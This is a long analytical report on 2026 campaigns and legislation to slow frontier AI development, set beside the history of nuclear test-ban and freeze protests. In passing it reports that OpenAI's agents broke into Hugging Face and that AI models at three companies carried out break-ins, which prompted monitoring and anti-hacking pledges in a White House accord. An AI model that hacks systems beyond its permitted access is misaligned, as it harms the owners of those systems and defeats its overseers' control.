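ControlAI also advised on the American bill that Sanders and Casar introduced in September, according to Mynet's *Yapay zekâda işler ciddileşti! “Çernobil boyutunda felaket” uyarısı geldi*. The bill goes further than the British one and would stop work on any system trained with at least 10²⁵ computing operations until a new federal department had hired its full staff and written safety rules. People who recklessly broke some provisions could go to prison for up to 20 years, according to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban* (2026).

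| Campaign | What it has done | What has followed |
|---|---|---|
| Superintelligence statement | Collected more than 70,000 signatures | Two bills with a similar aim, neither with its government's support |
| PauseAI | Held marches of several hundred people | No pause |
| Stop the AI Race | Brought 400 people to a march | No direct response from the companies |
| ControlAI | Briefed 279 lawmakers and over 90 congressional offices | Two debates in the House of Lords, a British bill, and advice on an American one |

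ControlAI claims to have "proven" that its method works. It has shown that a small group can get a bill introduced, and Sobel's bill would probably not exist in this form without it. But the bill came two months after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, so ControlAI cannot take all the credit for the timing. The break-in probably made lawmakers look for a response, and ControlAI had one ready. PauseAI says a movement should prepare for moments like this.

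### What moves legislators

Daniel and Kaylyn Schiff tested something close to ControlAI's first step, getting a busy lawmaker to pay attention. Working with an AI think tank, they emailed more than 7,300 U.S. state legislative offices. Some emails told a story about AI, some gave expert information, and the rest, for comparison, described only the think tank. Each email also presented AI as a matter of either technological competition or ethics. They then counted who clicked links, signed up for a webinar and attended it.

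Stories worked as well as expert information, even though AI policy is a technical subject. *In shaping AI policy stories about social impacts are just as important* (LSE, 2024), by the Schiffs, calls the stories "just as persuasive". That claim goes further than their measurements support, since a legislator can attend a webinar without changing their opinion. The result does suggest that legislators will listen to campaigners without scientific credentials, and also to lobbyists with a good story about a small business that regulation would ruin.

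In *How Responsive Are Legislators to Policy Information?*, Zelizer (2018) got closer to actual decisions by giving randomly chosen state legislators research on pending bills. His experiments suggest that staff briefings, cues from colleagues and group discussion can all affect legislators' positions. The influence of colleagues is encouraging for ControlAI, because each supporter it wins may influence others. But advice from a legislature's own staff may be more persuasive than advice from a group that wants a ban, and taking a position on an ordinary state bill is a much smaller commitment than stopping an industry.

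More recently, Schiff's *How new issues become polarized* examines whether AI is becoming a partisan issue, using a survey of 129 legislators from 44 states and case studies of AI laws in Idaho, Colorado and Illinois. The study is not an experiment, so it can't show which message would win a vote. Polarization is a real danger for the American ban, whose main sponsors are a Democrat and an independent who votes with the Democrats. By contrast, Republicans and Democrats jointly sponsored a July bill that would require companies to keep the ability to shut down their AI systems.

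ControlAI could test its method as it expands to the rest of the G7. It can't brief every lawmaker at once, so it could invite them in random order and, after six months, compare how many in the invited and not-yet-invited groups had sponsored a bill or spoken in a debate. The comparison would have to include everyone invited, even those who refused a meeting. Otherwise it would again mix the effect of the briefing with the sympathies of those who accepted.

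### Scientists across borders

Officials in Beijing learn little about the danger from a march in Britain or a briefing in Washington. Scientists from China and Western countries have tried to fill this gap through the International Dialogues on AI Safety. At a meeting in Beijing in March 2024, participants including Yoshua Bengio of Canada and Andrew Yao of China agreed on several "red lines", including that no AI should copy or improve itself without explicit human approval.

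Such exchanges may make each side think the other is more likely to hold back, which is what matters in a stag hunt. They may also correct the belief that only the other side's AI is dangerous, which in Tan's model gives a state an extra reason to go first. Engineers who compared their failures could remove that reason, though both sides would still want the prize.

Rendall and colleagues give another reason for sharing estimates. Tests of AI ability are imprecise, so two governments could both conclude that they are ahead and likely to win a war. Shared tests might prevent that mistake. But a government could also learn from them that it is behind, which would give it a reason to speed up.

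The scientists in these dialogues can't commit their governments to anything. An American official may suspect that a Chinese professor says only what the Communist Party allows, and a Chinese official may suspect that the Americans are there to slow China down. The dialogues are probably most useful for preparing technical proposals that governments can use when they decide to negotiate.

### Warnings that might attract competitors

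Telling people that AI could overpower humanity may make some of them want to own it. The history of the industry gives this objection some support, because people who took the danger seriously have founded competing companies. Elon Musk feared what Google might do with advanced AI, and in 2015 he helped found OpenAI, which became one of Google's strongest competitors. Amodei and others later left OpenAI, partly over safety, and founded Anthropic, which now competes with both.

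Miotti responds that whoever builds superintelligence would lose along with everyone else, because it would consist of swarms of AI systems "which no human can control". According to the models, this is the right message, since it lowers the perceived value of winning as well as raising the perceived risk. But an ambitious general may remember the power and assume that his own engineers can solve the control problem. He could see an appealing weapon in the British bill's definition of superintelligence, an AI that can "neutralise, displace, circumvent" human authorities.

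Campaigners can also reply that companies advertise the prize to investors every day, so governments hardly need ControlAI to learn of it. The objection was therefore stronger in 2015 than it is now. It still applies to countries that have no frontier developer, because ControlAI wants their governments to take superintelligence as seriously as nuclear war, and some governments responded to the danger of nuclear war by building nuclear weapons.

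### Restraint on one side only

All the countries where ControlAI works are democracies, as are all the members of the G7. A campaign that succeeded only in these countries would stop American and British developers but leave Chinese ones free to continue. Miotti accepts that national laws cannot solve this problem. He wants any American ban to come with agreements between countries and measures to deter development elsewhere. The British and American bills would each require the government to seek a global treaty.

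The pause in the American bill, however, would begin before any treaty, and hiring a department and writing its rules could easily take longer than the roughly seven months by which China trails. ChinaTalk's argument that Chinese developers depend on American models suggests that they would slow down too, but it concerned a modest slowdown. A complete halt might last long enough for them to learn to advance without those models. The bill's supporters could answer this concern better if the pause grew stricter as other countries joined. Stop the AI Race avoids the problem by making its pause conditional on every major developer in the world joining, but this gives each of them a veto.

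Rendall and colleagues think the United States has more room to act than it realises, because China does not yet seem determined to race to superintelligence. They recommend that the United States improve safety both on its own and through cooperation. Many safety measures, such as better security against model theft, wouldn't give China an advantage even if China did nothing in return. That makes them easier to defend than a unilateral pause, but they would do less to slow the race.

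### Extinction and present harms

Critics who study discrimination, surveillance or job losses often object that talk of extinction draws attention away from people AI is already hurting. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested this claim in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). In three survey experiments with 10,800 people, some participants saw headlines about catastrophe, while others saw headlines about immediate harms or benefits. The catastrophe headlines made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about immediate harms, which already concerned them more.

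The experiments are good evidence that people don't have a fixed amount of worry about AI. But a committee that holds hearings on superintelligence has less time for hearings on facial recognition, because a legislature's hours are limited. Nobody has tested whether campaigns about extinction risk change how lawmakers divide their time.

The two groups of campaigners have also begun to work together. PauseAI UK says that equal numbers of people from PauseAI and Pull the Plug, a group focused on existing harms, joined the February march in London. The alliance draws a bigger crowd, but its shared demand is vaguer because Pull the Plug wants citizens' assemblies to decide how AI should develop, and an assembly might not choose a pause.

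Anger about present harms may even help the campaign for broader AI regulation. Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute told Axios that anger about chatbots hurting children had produced a "Bernie to Bannon" coalition. He hopes that a law requiring tests for self-harm would break "the taboo that AI must always be unregulated" and lead to wider testing. But lawmakers might instead pass the child safety law, tell voters they had dealt with AI and move on.

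### The industry's money

Leading the Future, the largest committee against strict AI rules, started in August 2025 with backing from OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the investors behind Andreessen Horowitz. It is a super PAC, an American political committee that can spend unlimited sums on elections as long as it does not give the money to candidates or coordinate with them. Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, traces its method to Fairshake, a cryptocurrency committee. The method is to raise an enormous fund, spend heavily against a few opponents and help friendly candidates in both parties. If this works, other politicians will see that supporting AI regulation could hurt them at elections. Campaigners against the AI race hope to make supporting the race a similar electoral risk.

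Leading the Future chose to oppose Alex Bores, who wrote New York's AI law and ran for Congress in a Democratic primary in June 2026. It spent $8 million against him, according to NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*. Public First, a rival network that wants stricter rules and has money from Amodei and Anthropic, spent $15 million to support him. Sledge's analysis of federal filings puts the two networks' combined spending on the race slightly lower, at $21.3 million of the $50.7 million they spent on all primaries. Bores lost even though more money was spent for him than against him, so the spending against him can't fully explain his loss.

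His defeat also led OpenAI's employees to protest so strongly that Brockman dropped plans to give Leading the Future another $25 million. As the general election approached, the AI committees mostly avoided close races. Sledge found that only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested general elections by late October, and campaign finance observers told him the committees had realised how unpopular AI was.

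| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Wants | Light federal rules | Stricter rules |
| Spent on the midterms | At least $54 million | Over $63 million, by its own count |
| Candidates for Congress who won | 41 of 48, with two races still open | 10 of 17 |

Leading the Future's higher success rate is weak evidence of its influence, since many of its candidates had safe seats. A committee that backed 48 people in seats their parties win nine times in ten would expect about 43 winners even if it changed no votes. Leading the Future did take a risk in South Carolina, where its candidate lost. *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026) reports that two committees linked to Leading the Future spent $4.8 million on the Republican senator Darline Graham, who was defeated in a state that Trump had won by 18 points.

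Campaign spending doesn't guarantee a politician's support either. Leading the Future spent over $2 million on advertisements for Byron Donalds, who became governor-elect of Florida and then supported state AI rules that its donors oppose. But a donor may be satisfied with a meeting where it can ask for a weaker clause. Companies also buy this kind of access through lobbying. Axios' *AI+ Government* reports that Anthropic spent $1.6 million on lobbying in the first quarter of 2026, and that both Anthropic and OpenAI set company records.

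AI companies and their investors fund both sides of this fight, and a central dispute is whether one national system should replace state AI laws, according to UA.News' *AI-linked committees spent $4.8m backing losing Graham*. Either outcome could leave developers free to train models as fast as they like. PauseAI and ControlAI have far less money to pursue their much larger demands. Leading the Future's campaign against Bores alone cost more than 30 times the €200,000 in PauseAI's funding scenario.

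Opponents of regulation also have the easier task, because they only need to block a bill. The Democrats won 56 seats in the Senate and at least 259 in the House of Representatives (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). A bill usually needs 60 votes in the Senate, and Wiblin, in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, thinks a strong AI bill could probably get them. Overriding a Trump veto would take 67 senators and 290 representatives. Even if every Democrat voted in favour, supporters would need 11 Republican senators and about 31 Republican representatives. Wiblin suggests starting with measures that both parties already like, such as protection for whistleblowers at AI companies, and adding AI measures to bills that Congress has to pass anyway.

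## Whether public protest slowed the nuclear arms race

Large protest movements preceded two important nuclear treaties. In 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain agreed to ban nuclear tests everywhere except underground, and in 1987 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to destroy their intermediate-range missiles. Campaigners against the AI race often cite this history as proof that ordinary people can slow a dangerous competition, but historians disagree about how much the protests contributed to either treaty.

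Lawrence Wittner, who wrote a three-volume history of the disarmament movement, makes the strongest claim for the effect of protest. In a talk summarised in the Wilson Center's *Confronting the Bomb*, he called public opinion the critical factor in governments' decisions to limit nuclear weapons, and pointed out that governments did most when the movement was strongest. This timing is weak evidence that protest caused the limits, since one frightening event can lead to both protests and negotiations. Better relations between the superpowers may also have encouraged both. Boyer (1984), in *From Activism to Apathy*, notes that American opposition to nuclear testing fell when relations with the Soviet Union got worse and rose when they improved. The order of events and leaders' private remarks are better evidence of protest's effect than this overlap in timing.

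### Fallout and the first movement

In 1954 an American hydrogen bomb test in the Pacific was nearly twice as powerful as its designers had expected. Fallout, the radioactive dust from the explosion, reached a Japanese fishing boat and probably contributed to the death of one of its crew. Burr and Montford (2003), in *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963*, count 231 atmospheric tests by the three nuclear powers between 1953 and 1958. Radioactive rain fell on Chicago in 1955, and by 1959 strontium-90, a dangerous isotope, was showing up in wheat and milk.

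The best-known American protest group, the National Committee for a Sane Nuclear Policy (SANE), began in 1957 with a newspaper advertisement against nuclear testing. In 1960 it drew thousands to a rally in New York, and 5,000 of them marched to the United Nations. By then the Soviet Union, the United States and Britain had suspended their tests. The Soviet Union had announced a halt in March 1958, and the other two joined a moratorium that October. In late 1959, 77% of Americans wanted the moratorium to continue.

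The declassified records Burr and Montford collected show that American leaders worried about opinion, though often opinion abroad. In 1954, President Dwight Eisenhower told his National Security Council, "Everybody seems to think that we're skunks, saber-rattlers and warmongers." Four years later his secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, asked whether better weapons were worth "the moral isolation of the United States", and warned that the country could lose allies such as Japan and Germany. These remarks are good evidence that protest helped bring about the moratorium.

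A government can also negotiate for the sake of appearances. In January 1959 Dulles insisted that the United States keep seeking a ban on all tests, even if there was only one chance in a hundred that Moscow would accept American terms, because otherwise the United States would be blamed when the talks failed. Restraint also seemed to require little military sacrifice at the time, since a panel under the physicist Hans Bethe had advised Eisenhower that a ban would leave the United States ahead in nearly every class of weapon.

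The moratorium ended despite public support when the Soviet Union resumed testing in September 1961, during a crisis over Berlin. The United States followed within weeks, and the two countries tested more than 200 weapons in 1961 and 1962.

### Why a treaty came in 1963

In 1959, 1961 and 1962, the United States proposed a test ban that exempted underground tests, but the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, kept refusing until the late spring of 1963. Protest in the West had been strong for years by then, so protest alone can't explain why he changed his mind.

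The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 fits the timing better. The leaders became more willing to compromise soon afterwards, as would be expected if fear of war brought them together. Khrushchev was also quarrelling with China, which wanted its own bomb. The American negotiator, Averell Harriman, thought Khrushchev hoped to isolate China by making it refuse a popular treaty. President John F. Kennedy had a similar aim, because he feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s and was particularly worried about China.

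The movement did have one direct influence on the negotiations. Wittner's *Looking Back* describes how Norman Cousins, a magazine editor and co-chair of SANE, carried messages between Kennedy and Khrushchev. In April 1963 Cousins found Khrushchev furious about American demands for inspections, and after six hours persuaded him to accept that the dispute was an honest misunderstanding. Cousins then urged Kennedy to make a speech calling for an end to the Cold War, and wrote a draft that Kennedy's speechwriter used. Kennedy gave the speech on 10 June, Khrushchev praised it, and the three governments signed the treaty on 5 August.

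Cousins's diplomacy is stronger evidence of influence than the size of any rally, but he had unusual access to powerful people, and Kennedy might have found another messenger. Two of Kennedy's officials later gave the wider movement much of the credit. History News Network's *The Anniversary the Media--and President Bush--Ignored* quotes Glenn Seaborg, who ran the Atomic Energy Commission, on the "persistent pressure" from movements around the world, and reports that Jerome Wiesner, Kennedy's science adviser, mainly credited SANE, Women Strike for Peace and the chemist Linus Pauling. Both men knew the negotiations well, though they spoke from memory.

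#### The argument over inspections

Underground tests were hard to tell from small earthquakes. American officials wanted to inspect 20 suspicious tremors a year in the Soviet Union, about a fifth of the total. Khrushchev would accept two or three, and Kennedy was eventually willing to consider five. Suppose there were 100 such tremors, five of them were hidden Soviet tests, and inspectors chose sites at random.

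| Inspections a year | Chance of finding at least one hidden test |
|---|---|
| 20 | 68% |
| 5 | 23% |
| 3 | 14% |

Good intelligence would have improved these chances, but the final difference between five inspections and three was small. The leaders had other reasons to disagree. Conservative senators wanted an ironclad system, and Khrushchev wrote in his memoirs that inspectors would have discovered how weak his forces were.

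Atmospheric tests were much easier to detect from a distance than underground tests, so a ban on them needed no inspectors. They also produced the fallout people feared. Either protest or ease of verification could therefore explain why the treaty banned them. Protest probably helps explain why the governments wanted a ban, and the failure to agree on inspections explains why they left out underground tests.

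### What continued after the treaty

The Senate approved the treaty by 80 votes to 19, after the Joint Chiefs of Staff made their support conditional on White House promises about further testing and better monitoring. Weapons laboratories then moved their testing underground. According to Boyer, the United States conducted more tests in the five years after the treaty than in the five years before it. The earlier period includes nearly three years of moratorium, so this comparison makes the treaty look worse than it was, but testing clearly did not slow much. American engineers also developed missiles that could each carry up to 16 separately targeted warheads.

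France and China refused to sign the treaty. France conducted 50 more atmospheric tests, and China conducted 23 between 1964 and 1980. The treaty still did a great deal for public health because the countries that had done most of the atmospheric testing stopped. A 2001 US government study tentatively estimated that fallout from tests in the 1950s may have caused more than 11,000 deaths in the United States.

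The movement collapsed once the visible danger was gone. The share of Americans who named war, especially nuclear war, as the country's most urgent problem fell from 64% in 1959 to 16% by 1965. The Student Peace Union's conventions had attracted hundreds of delegates, but only 25 came in the spring of 1964, and the group disbanded.

This campaign completed the first three steps in the chain of persuasion and produced a rule, but the rule did not change what either superpower could gain from a better warhead. The rule may even have made the race easier to continue by removing voters' main complaint.

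### The freeze campaign

The second movement started with a proposal that applied equally to both superpowers. Peace groups had been asking the United States to stop making nuclear weapons, whatever the Soviet Union did. In December 1979 Randall Forsberg, a defence researcher, told them that most Americans would agree if they asked both countries to stop. Wittner, in *The Nuclear Freeze and Its Impact*, describes what followed:

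- In March 1982, 159 of the 180 Vermont town meetings that voted on a freeze supported it.
- In June nearly a million people attended a rally in New York, more than 2,000 times as many as marched against the AI race in San Francisco in 2026.
- In the autumn voters in nine of ten states approved freeze referendums. About a third of the American electorate had a chance to vote on the issue.
- Five polls in 1983 found average support of 72%, with 20% opposed.

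The House of Representatives passed a freeze resolution in 1983, but the Senate defeated one. President Ronald Reagan easily won re-election in 1984 against opponents whose platform included a freeze, and he never negotiated one.

Reagan's administration had nevertheless taken the movement seriously. Robert McFarlane, his national security adviser, told Wittner that it threatened congressional support for new weapons and might have affected the 1984 election. Officials from the Pentagon, the CIA and other agencies formed a group to campaign against the movement, and *The SDI* also describes this group. In April 1982, weeks after senators announced a freeze resolution, Reagan told protesters "I'm with you" and began saying that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought".

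Protesters can change a government's language more easily than its policy, but there is some evidence from a private conversation that policy changed too. According to the memoirs of George Shultz, the secretary of state, Reagan told him in autumn 1983 that if arms control remained an issue, he might propose to the Soviet leader that they eliminate all nuclear weapons. Some conservatives thought the protesters had won. In *Reagan and Nuclear Disarmament*, Wittner quotes the activist Terry Dolan's complaint that the peace movement had "co-opted the administration", but calls this exaggerated.

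Stan Riveles, a retired arms control negotiator, replied to Wittner at the Wilson Center that officials shaped public opinion as well as responded to it. His example was the "zero option", Reagan's 1981 offer to cancel the planned deployment of American intermediate-range missiles in Europe if the Soviet Union gave up its own. Riveles said the administration expected Moscow to refuse, and made the offer to win public support for deployment.

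The zero option also came before the largest American protests. Wittner's *The Surprising Effect of the Nuclear Freeze Movement* credits pressure from Western European leaders with reopening the question of talks in early 1981, so European opinion probably mattered more at that stage. But even an insincere offer can have consequences. In 1987 Mikhail Gorbachev, Soviet leader since 1985, accepted a very similar bargain, and Reagan would have been embarrassed to reject his own proposal.

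### Reagan's diary and "The Day After"

People who think culture can change policy often cite "The Day After", a television film about a nuclear attack on Kansas. Reagan watched it before it aired and wrote in his diary on 10 October 1983 that it was "very effective & left me greatly depressed" (Reagan, 1983, *Diary Entry*). About 100 million Americans watched the broadcast on 20 November, according to notes published with the diary.

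The rest of the October entry gives less support to the usual story. Reagan wrote that the country had to do everything it could "to have a deterrent" and make sure there was never a nuclear war, a conclusion he could have drawn from his existing policy. On 18 November he called the film "anti-nuke" propaganda and wrote that his administration would "take it over" and present it as a reason to continue what it was doing.

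The November entry also mentions two other possible influences. Reagan had just had a "most sobering" briefing on American plans for nuclear war, and he thought the Soviets were so "paranoid about being attacked" that someone ought to reassure them. The diary is good evidence that the film upset him, but it doesn't show how much the film affected his thinking compared with the briefing or his concern about Soviet fears. It also doesn't record any policy change that resulted from the film.

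### Scientists and other experts

Matthew Evangelista, a political scientist, gives more credit to scientists and doctors who met their counterparts across the Cold War divide. Some met at the Pugwash conferences, where scientists from both sides discussed arms control. Abrams (2001), reviewing Evangelista's book *Unarmed Forces*, finds his case strong. Evangelista argues that the scientists' and doctors' ideas contributed to Gorbachev's decision to stop Soviet nuclear tests in July 1985 without waiting for the United States.

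Access to the right person mattered more than the number of supporters. In *The paradox of state strength*, Evangelista (1995) finds that these experts had considerable success in the 1980s but became less effective after 1989, when Soviet politics opened up and they could campaign more freely. A likely reason is that, before then, an expert who convinced the all-powerful leader did not need to convince anyone else.

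*The emergence of cooperation* (Adler, 1992) studies a different agreement, the 1972 treaty limiting defences against ballistic missiles. American strategists and scientists had argued that such defences could make the arms race worse, as in a security dilemma. The American government adopted their ideas as a basis for negotiation, and the ideas then spread to Soviet officials. Adler notes that SANE sometimes helped the arms controllers, though it wanted a much more radical kind of peace.

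The 1972 treaty fits poorly with Wittner's view, because Boyer describes the period as one of public apathy about nuclear weapons. Governments can evidently make an arms agreement without a mass movement. But the missile limits they agreed to at the same time did not restrict the number of warheads on each missile, so the experts' success still allowed the race to continue.

### Explaining the 1987 treaty

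There are at least five explanations for the 1987 treaty, and each leads one to expect somewhat different events.

| Explanation | What it predicts | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public protest | Leaders change course when protest peaks | Reagan changed his language in 1982 | The movement had faded by 1987 |
| Scientists' contacts | Soviet proposals resemble the scientists' ideas | Gorbachev's 1985 halt to testing | They do not explain why Reagan agreed |
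| Soviet economic weakness | Moscow cuts its forces to save money, whoever leads it | Gorbachev's later cut of 500,000 troops | Earlier leaders with a weak economy made no such cuts in the 1980s |
| Gorbachev's own choices | Policy changes soon after he takes office | The main concessions came after March 1985 | They leave open where his ideas came from |
| American military build-up | Moscow concedes once new missiles arrive | The missiles reached Europe in 1983, before the deal | No deal followed until Gorbachev took power |

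Brooks and Wohlforth complain that scholars have produced dozens of models of how ideas influenced Soviet policy, but very few of how economic decline did. Evangelista, in *Explaining the Cold War's end*, agrees that few people would deny the economy a role. A weak economy can give a leader a reason to cut spending without determining which weapons he gives up, so Gorbachev could have been responding to the economy and still have learned from scientists. Gorbachev said in 1988 that his "new thinking" had absorbed the demands of antiwar groups and of physicians' and scientists' movements. He may have meant it, but he also had a reason to flatter Western audiences.

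Supporters of the build-up have a strong argument that a freeze in 1982 would have left the United States with less to trade in the 1987 treaty. It would have kept new American missiles out of Europe but left the existing Soviet ones in place. The treaty may therefore have depended partly on the freeze movement's failure. But Gorbachev cut half a million troops in 1988 without getting anything in return, which suggests he might have given up some missiles anyway.

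The evidence that protest had an effect is strongest for the United States, where it made talk of winning a nuclear war politically damaging and gave Reagan a reason to look for a negotiating partner. Protest explains Soviet concessions much less well. Reagan might have been slower to respond to Gorbachev without the freeze campaign, but the campaign would probably not have produced a treaty with a different Soviet leader.

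Wittner goes too far when he says the campaign had secured its objectives by the early 1990s. The Soviet Union was collapsing by then, which would have ended much of the competition anyway. According to Evangelista, even after the 1987 treaty, President George H. W. Bush and his secretary of state, James Baker, seemed concerned with protecting plans to modernise shorter-range nuclear weapons.

### How far the comparison with AI goes

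Campaigners could warn parents about fallout in milk, a harm that was easy to picture. The psychiatrist Jerome Frank observed in 1967 that, once tests went underground, people scarcely thought about nuclear missiles because they could not be "seen, felt, tasted, or smelled". Jain thinks the danger from AI also seems theoretical to most voters. Politicians could move unpopular data centres elsewhere without slowing the AI race, much as they moved nuclear tests underground.

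AI also has far more commercial value than a nuclear test. Robert Rubin, a former US treasury secretary, has urged the United States and China to learn from Cold War arms control. The head of a cyberspace research institute at Fudan University replied in the Global Times that governments can't simply copy nuclear rules, because AI is a general-purpose technology, though he thinks the principle of reciprocal limits still applies. Nuclear technology had civilian uses too, and Boyer thinks the promise of cheap nuclear power helped reduce fear of the bomb in the 1960s. The effect could be stronger with AI, since many people already use it every day.

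Three governments could end most atmospheric testing in 1963 because they did most of it and controlled the weapons. Private companies build the leading AI models, so a government that wants to stop them has to pass a law or persuade them. Military contractors also had an interest in continuing the nuclear arms race, but Boyer doubts their influence explains public apathy, because they remained powerful while public concern rose and fell.

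Governments could detect atmospheric tests from a distance, but they would find limits on military software much harder to check. The nuclear record also shows that exaggerated doubts about checking can delay an agreement. In 1959 American officials told the Soviets that underground tests were harder to identify than experts had thought, relying on an Air Force estimate that greatly overstated the number of small Soviet earthquakes. Because the work was so secret, nobody found the mistake for several years. *The politics of verification* (1993) argues that opponents of a complete test ban later misrepresented the uncertainties in American monitoring as a fatal flaw, and so helped keep testing going.

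## What governments have done under public pressure

Governments took years to respond to protests against nuclear weapons, but had only a few months to respond to the alarm about AI in 2026. In that time the United States agreed to a voluntary accord with six companies and held talks on AI with China. Some American states had already passed AI laws. Nearly all of these measures leave developers free to train models as fast as they like.

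### How often policy follows opinion

Political scientists disagree about how much influence ordinary voters have. *Effects of Public Opinion on Policy* (Page and Shapiro, 1983) examined 357 changes in American opinion between 1935 and 1979. Policy then moved in the same direction as opinion in 43% of cases, moved in the opposite direction in 22%, and stayed the same in 33%. It followed opinion more often when the change was large and the issue was prominent.

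Gilens and Page (2014) were more pessimistic in *Testing Theories of American Politics*, which covers 1,779 proposed policy changes. Even when 80% of the public wanted a change, the government made it only about 43% of the time. When they controlled for the preferences of affluent people and organised interest groups, the views of average citizens had almost no separate effect. Branham, Soroka and Wlezien (2017) replied in *When Do the Rich Win?* that affluent and middle-income Americans agreed on about 90% of these proposals. When they disagreed, the affluent got their way only slightly more than half the time.

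Protest can help, at least when a political party is ready to use it. *Do Political Protests Matter?* (Madestam, Shoag and colleagues, 2013) compares places where it rained on 15 April 2009, the day of the conservative Tea Party's first big rallies, with places that stayed dry. More people protested in the dry places, and those places later cast more Republican votes and had representatives who voted more conservatively. Because rain is luck, this is better evidence that protest has an effect than the timing of the nuclear protests. But Tea Party supporters could vote for Republicans, and neither major American party had made slowing AI its cause.

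A majority that wants to slow AI therefore has a difficult task, because it has to get the government to change its policy, while its opponents only need the policy to stay as it is. Concern about competition with China makes the task harder.

### What six companies promised the White House

On 29 September 2026 Trump and the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes much of the text. Each company promised four things:

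1. To monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, during training and in use, and to keep them from hacking into other systems.
2. To give an internal team the job of checking that these controls work.
3. To have an independent auditor or evaluator check them too.
4. To have an independent committee of its board receive the reports and make sure the company fixes any problems.

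The companies can still decide almost everything else. According to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, the accord names no common auditor and no single method of testing. One company could pass after a month of difficult tests and another after a week of easy ones. Each company's auditors report to its own board, and the accord sets no penalty for ignoring them.

Trump prefers to call all AI "super intelligence". On the day of the signing, he also ordered federal agencies to use the term where the law allows and to propose a legal definition within 60 days. Campaigners use "superintelligence" much more narrowly. If the official definition is as broad as Trump's usage, a bill to ban superintelligence could sound like a bill to ban all AI.

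The break-ins by AI models in 2026 explain the content of the accord better than public opinion does. The accord's four promises don't mention jobs, electricity bills or chatbots that befriend children, all of which voters complained about. They do mention hacking, and *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) connects that wording with break-ins that three signatories had disclosed.

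The companies' own preferences probably explain why the accord's commitments are so modest. Two weeks earlier, Anthropic and OpenAI had offered to admit outside evaluators, so the promise of an outside auditor added little for them. That promise may matter more for companies that had offered nothing. Public worry could have influenced the timing, five weeks before an election, but that is a guess about Trump's motives.

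Gan predicts that the accord will not slow the race, because a company that passes its audit still gains just as much from finishing first. A later law could change this by letting auditors stop a training run or a release. The signatories allowed for legislation when they wrote that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations".

### The argument from China in Washington

Trump was unwilling to go further. In Shenzhen in November, he called the technology "almost completely good", with "some bad elements", according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. He said "we have to watch it" but opposed any rules that would stifle it.

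Republican leaders in Congress cited competition with China as their reason for opposing a moratorium. On 15 September, three days after Amodei called for a slower pace, House Speaker Mike Johnson said that the United States would lose its competitive edge over China with one, and that AI companies can regulate themselves. Qi also reports a milder statement from Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who wanted developers held accountable for what they build but thought it important to stay ahead of China.

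Johnson's argument is a reasonable objection to a long American halt that China does not join. It is much weaker against a joint slowdown, or against a delay of a few months by a country that leads by about seven months. It does not apply to rules that make companies disclose accidents. A politician can avoid discussing the other proposals by answering the most extreme one.

Belief in a race with China is the simplest explanation for the refusal, because Trump and Johnson both gave it as their reason. Amodei made that reason easier to give when he told CBS News that the "toughest dilemma" in his proposal was what to do if China and other adversaries did not slow down too. Lobbying by the leading developers can't easily explain the refusal, since they had just publicly asked for a slower pace. But their lobbyists may have said something different in private, and chipmakers and investors also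 gain from speed.

Republican politicians also face less pressure from their own voters, who are less likely than Democrats to think that AI is developing too fast.

### State laws on disclosure

State legislators had less reason than federal officials to worry about China. California and New York both passed laws on frontier AI developers in 2025. An older Illinois law applies to employers instead.

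| Law | Takes effect | Who must comply | Main duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | 1 January 2026 | Frontier developers, with the strictest duties for those earning over $500 million a year | Publish a safety plan and follow it; report serious incidents, usually within 15 days |
| New York's RAISE Act | 1 January 2027 | Large frontier developers | Publish a safety plan; report serious incidents within 72 hours |
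| Illinois's HB 3773 | 1 January 2026 | Employers | Tell workers when AI plays a part in decisions about their jobs; avoid discrimination |

The New York date comes from Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026). None of the three laws limits how fast a company may train a model or sets a minimum time for testing it.

Lawmakers in California and New York had first passed stronger bills. California's SB 1047, which opponents said would help China, would have required safety tests and let the state sue over models that threatened severe harm. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024, objecting that it singled out the largest models without considering how risky their uses were. A year later he signed SB 53. The bill New York's legislature passed in June 2025 would have barred developers from releasing models that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor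 Kathy Hochul negotiated changes before signing it, and the final law relies on disclosure instead.

Polls found majorities for regulation throughout this period, so public opinion may explain why the governors signed a law at all, but not why they preferred the weaker versions. Industry opposition is a better explanation. OpenAI and many investors opposed SB 1047, while Anthropic endorsed SB 53. The governors may also have feared for their states' economies even without lobbying. The Hugging Face break-in happened after both laws were complete, so it can't explain either.

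One provision of SB 53 could affect the speed of AI development. A large developer can be fined for breaking its own published safety plan, so a promise to delay a dangerous model becomes enforceable once it is in the plan. But the maximum fine is $1 million per violation, an amount Anthropic spent on computing power and infrastructure about every 13 minutes in the third quarter of 2026. The rule also gives a company's lawyers a reason to keep firm promises out of the plan.

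A race might slow if labs published their discoveries about capability. In Gan's model, when every lab does this immediately, none can get ahead, so they all slow to the pace they would choose together. Publishing safety plans and incident reports doesn't have this effect, because rivals learn little from them about how to build a better model. Gan notes that published discoveries would also reach foreign competitors, so an American government that fears China is unlikely to require labs to publish them.

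### After the midterm elections

In NBC's exit poll for the November 2026 midterms, two thirds of voters said AI would do society more harm than good, according to NDTV Profit. Dozens of Democrats won after campaigning against technology companies, although the cost of living and corruption mattered more to most voters.

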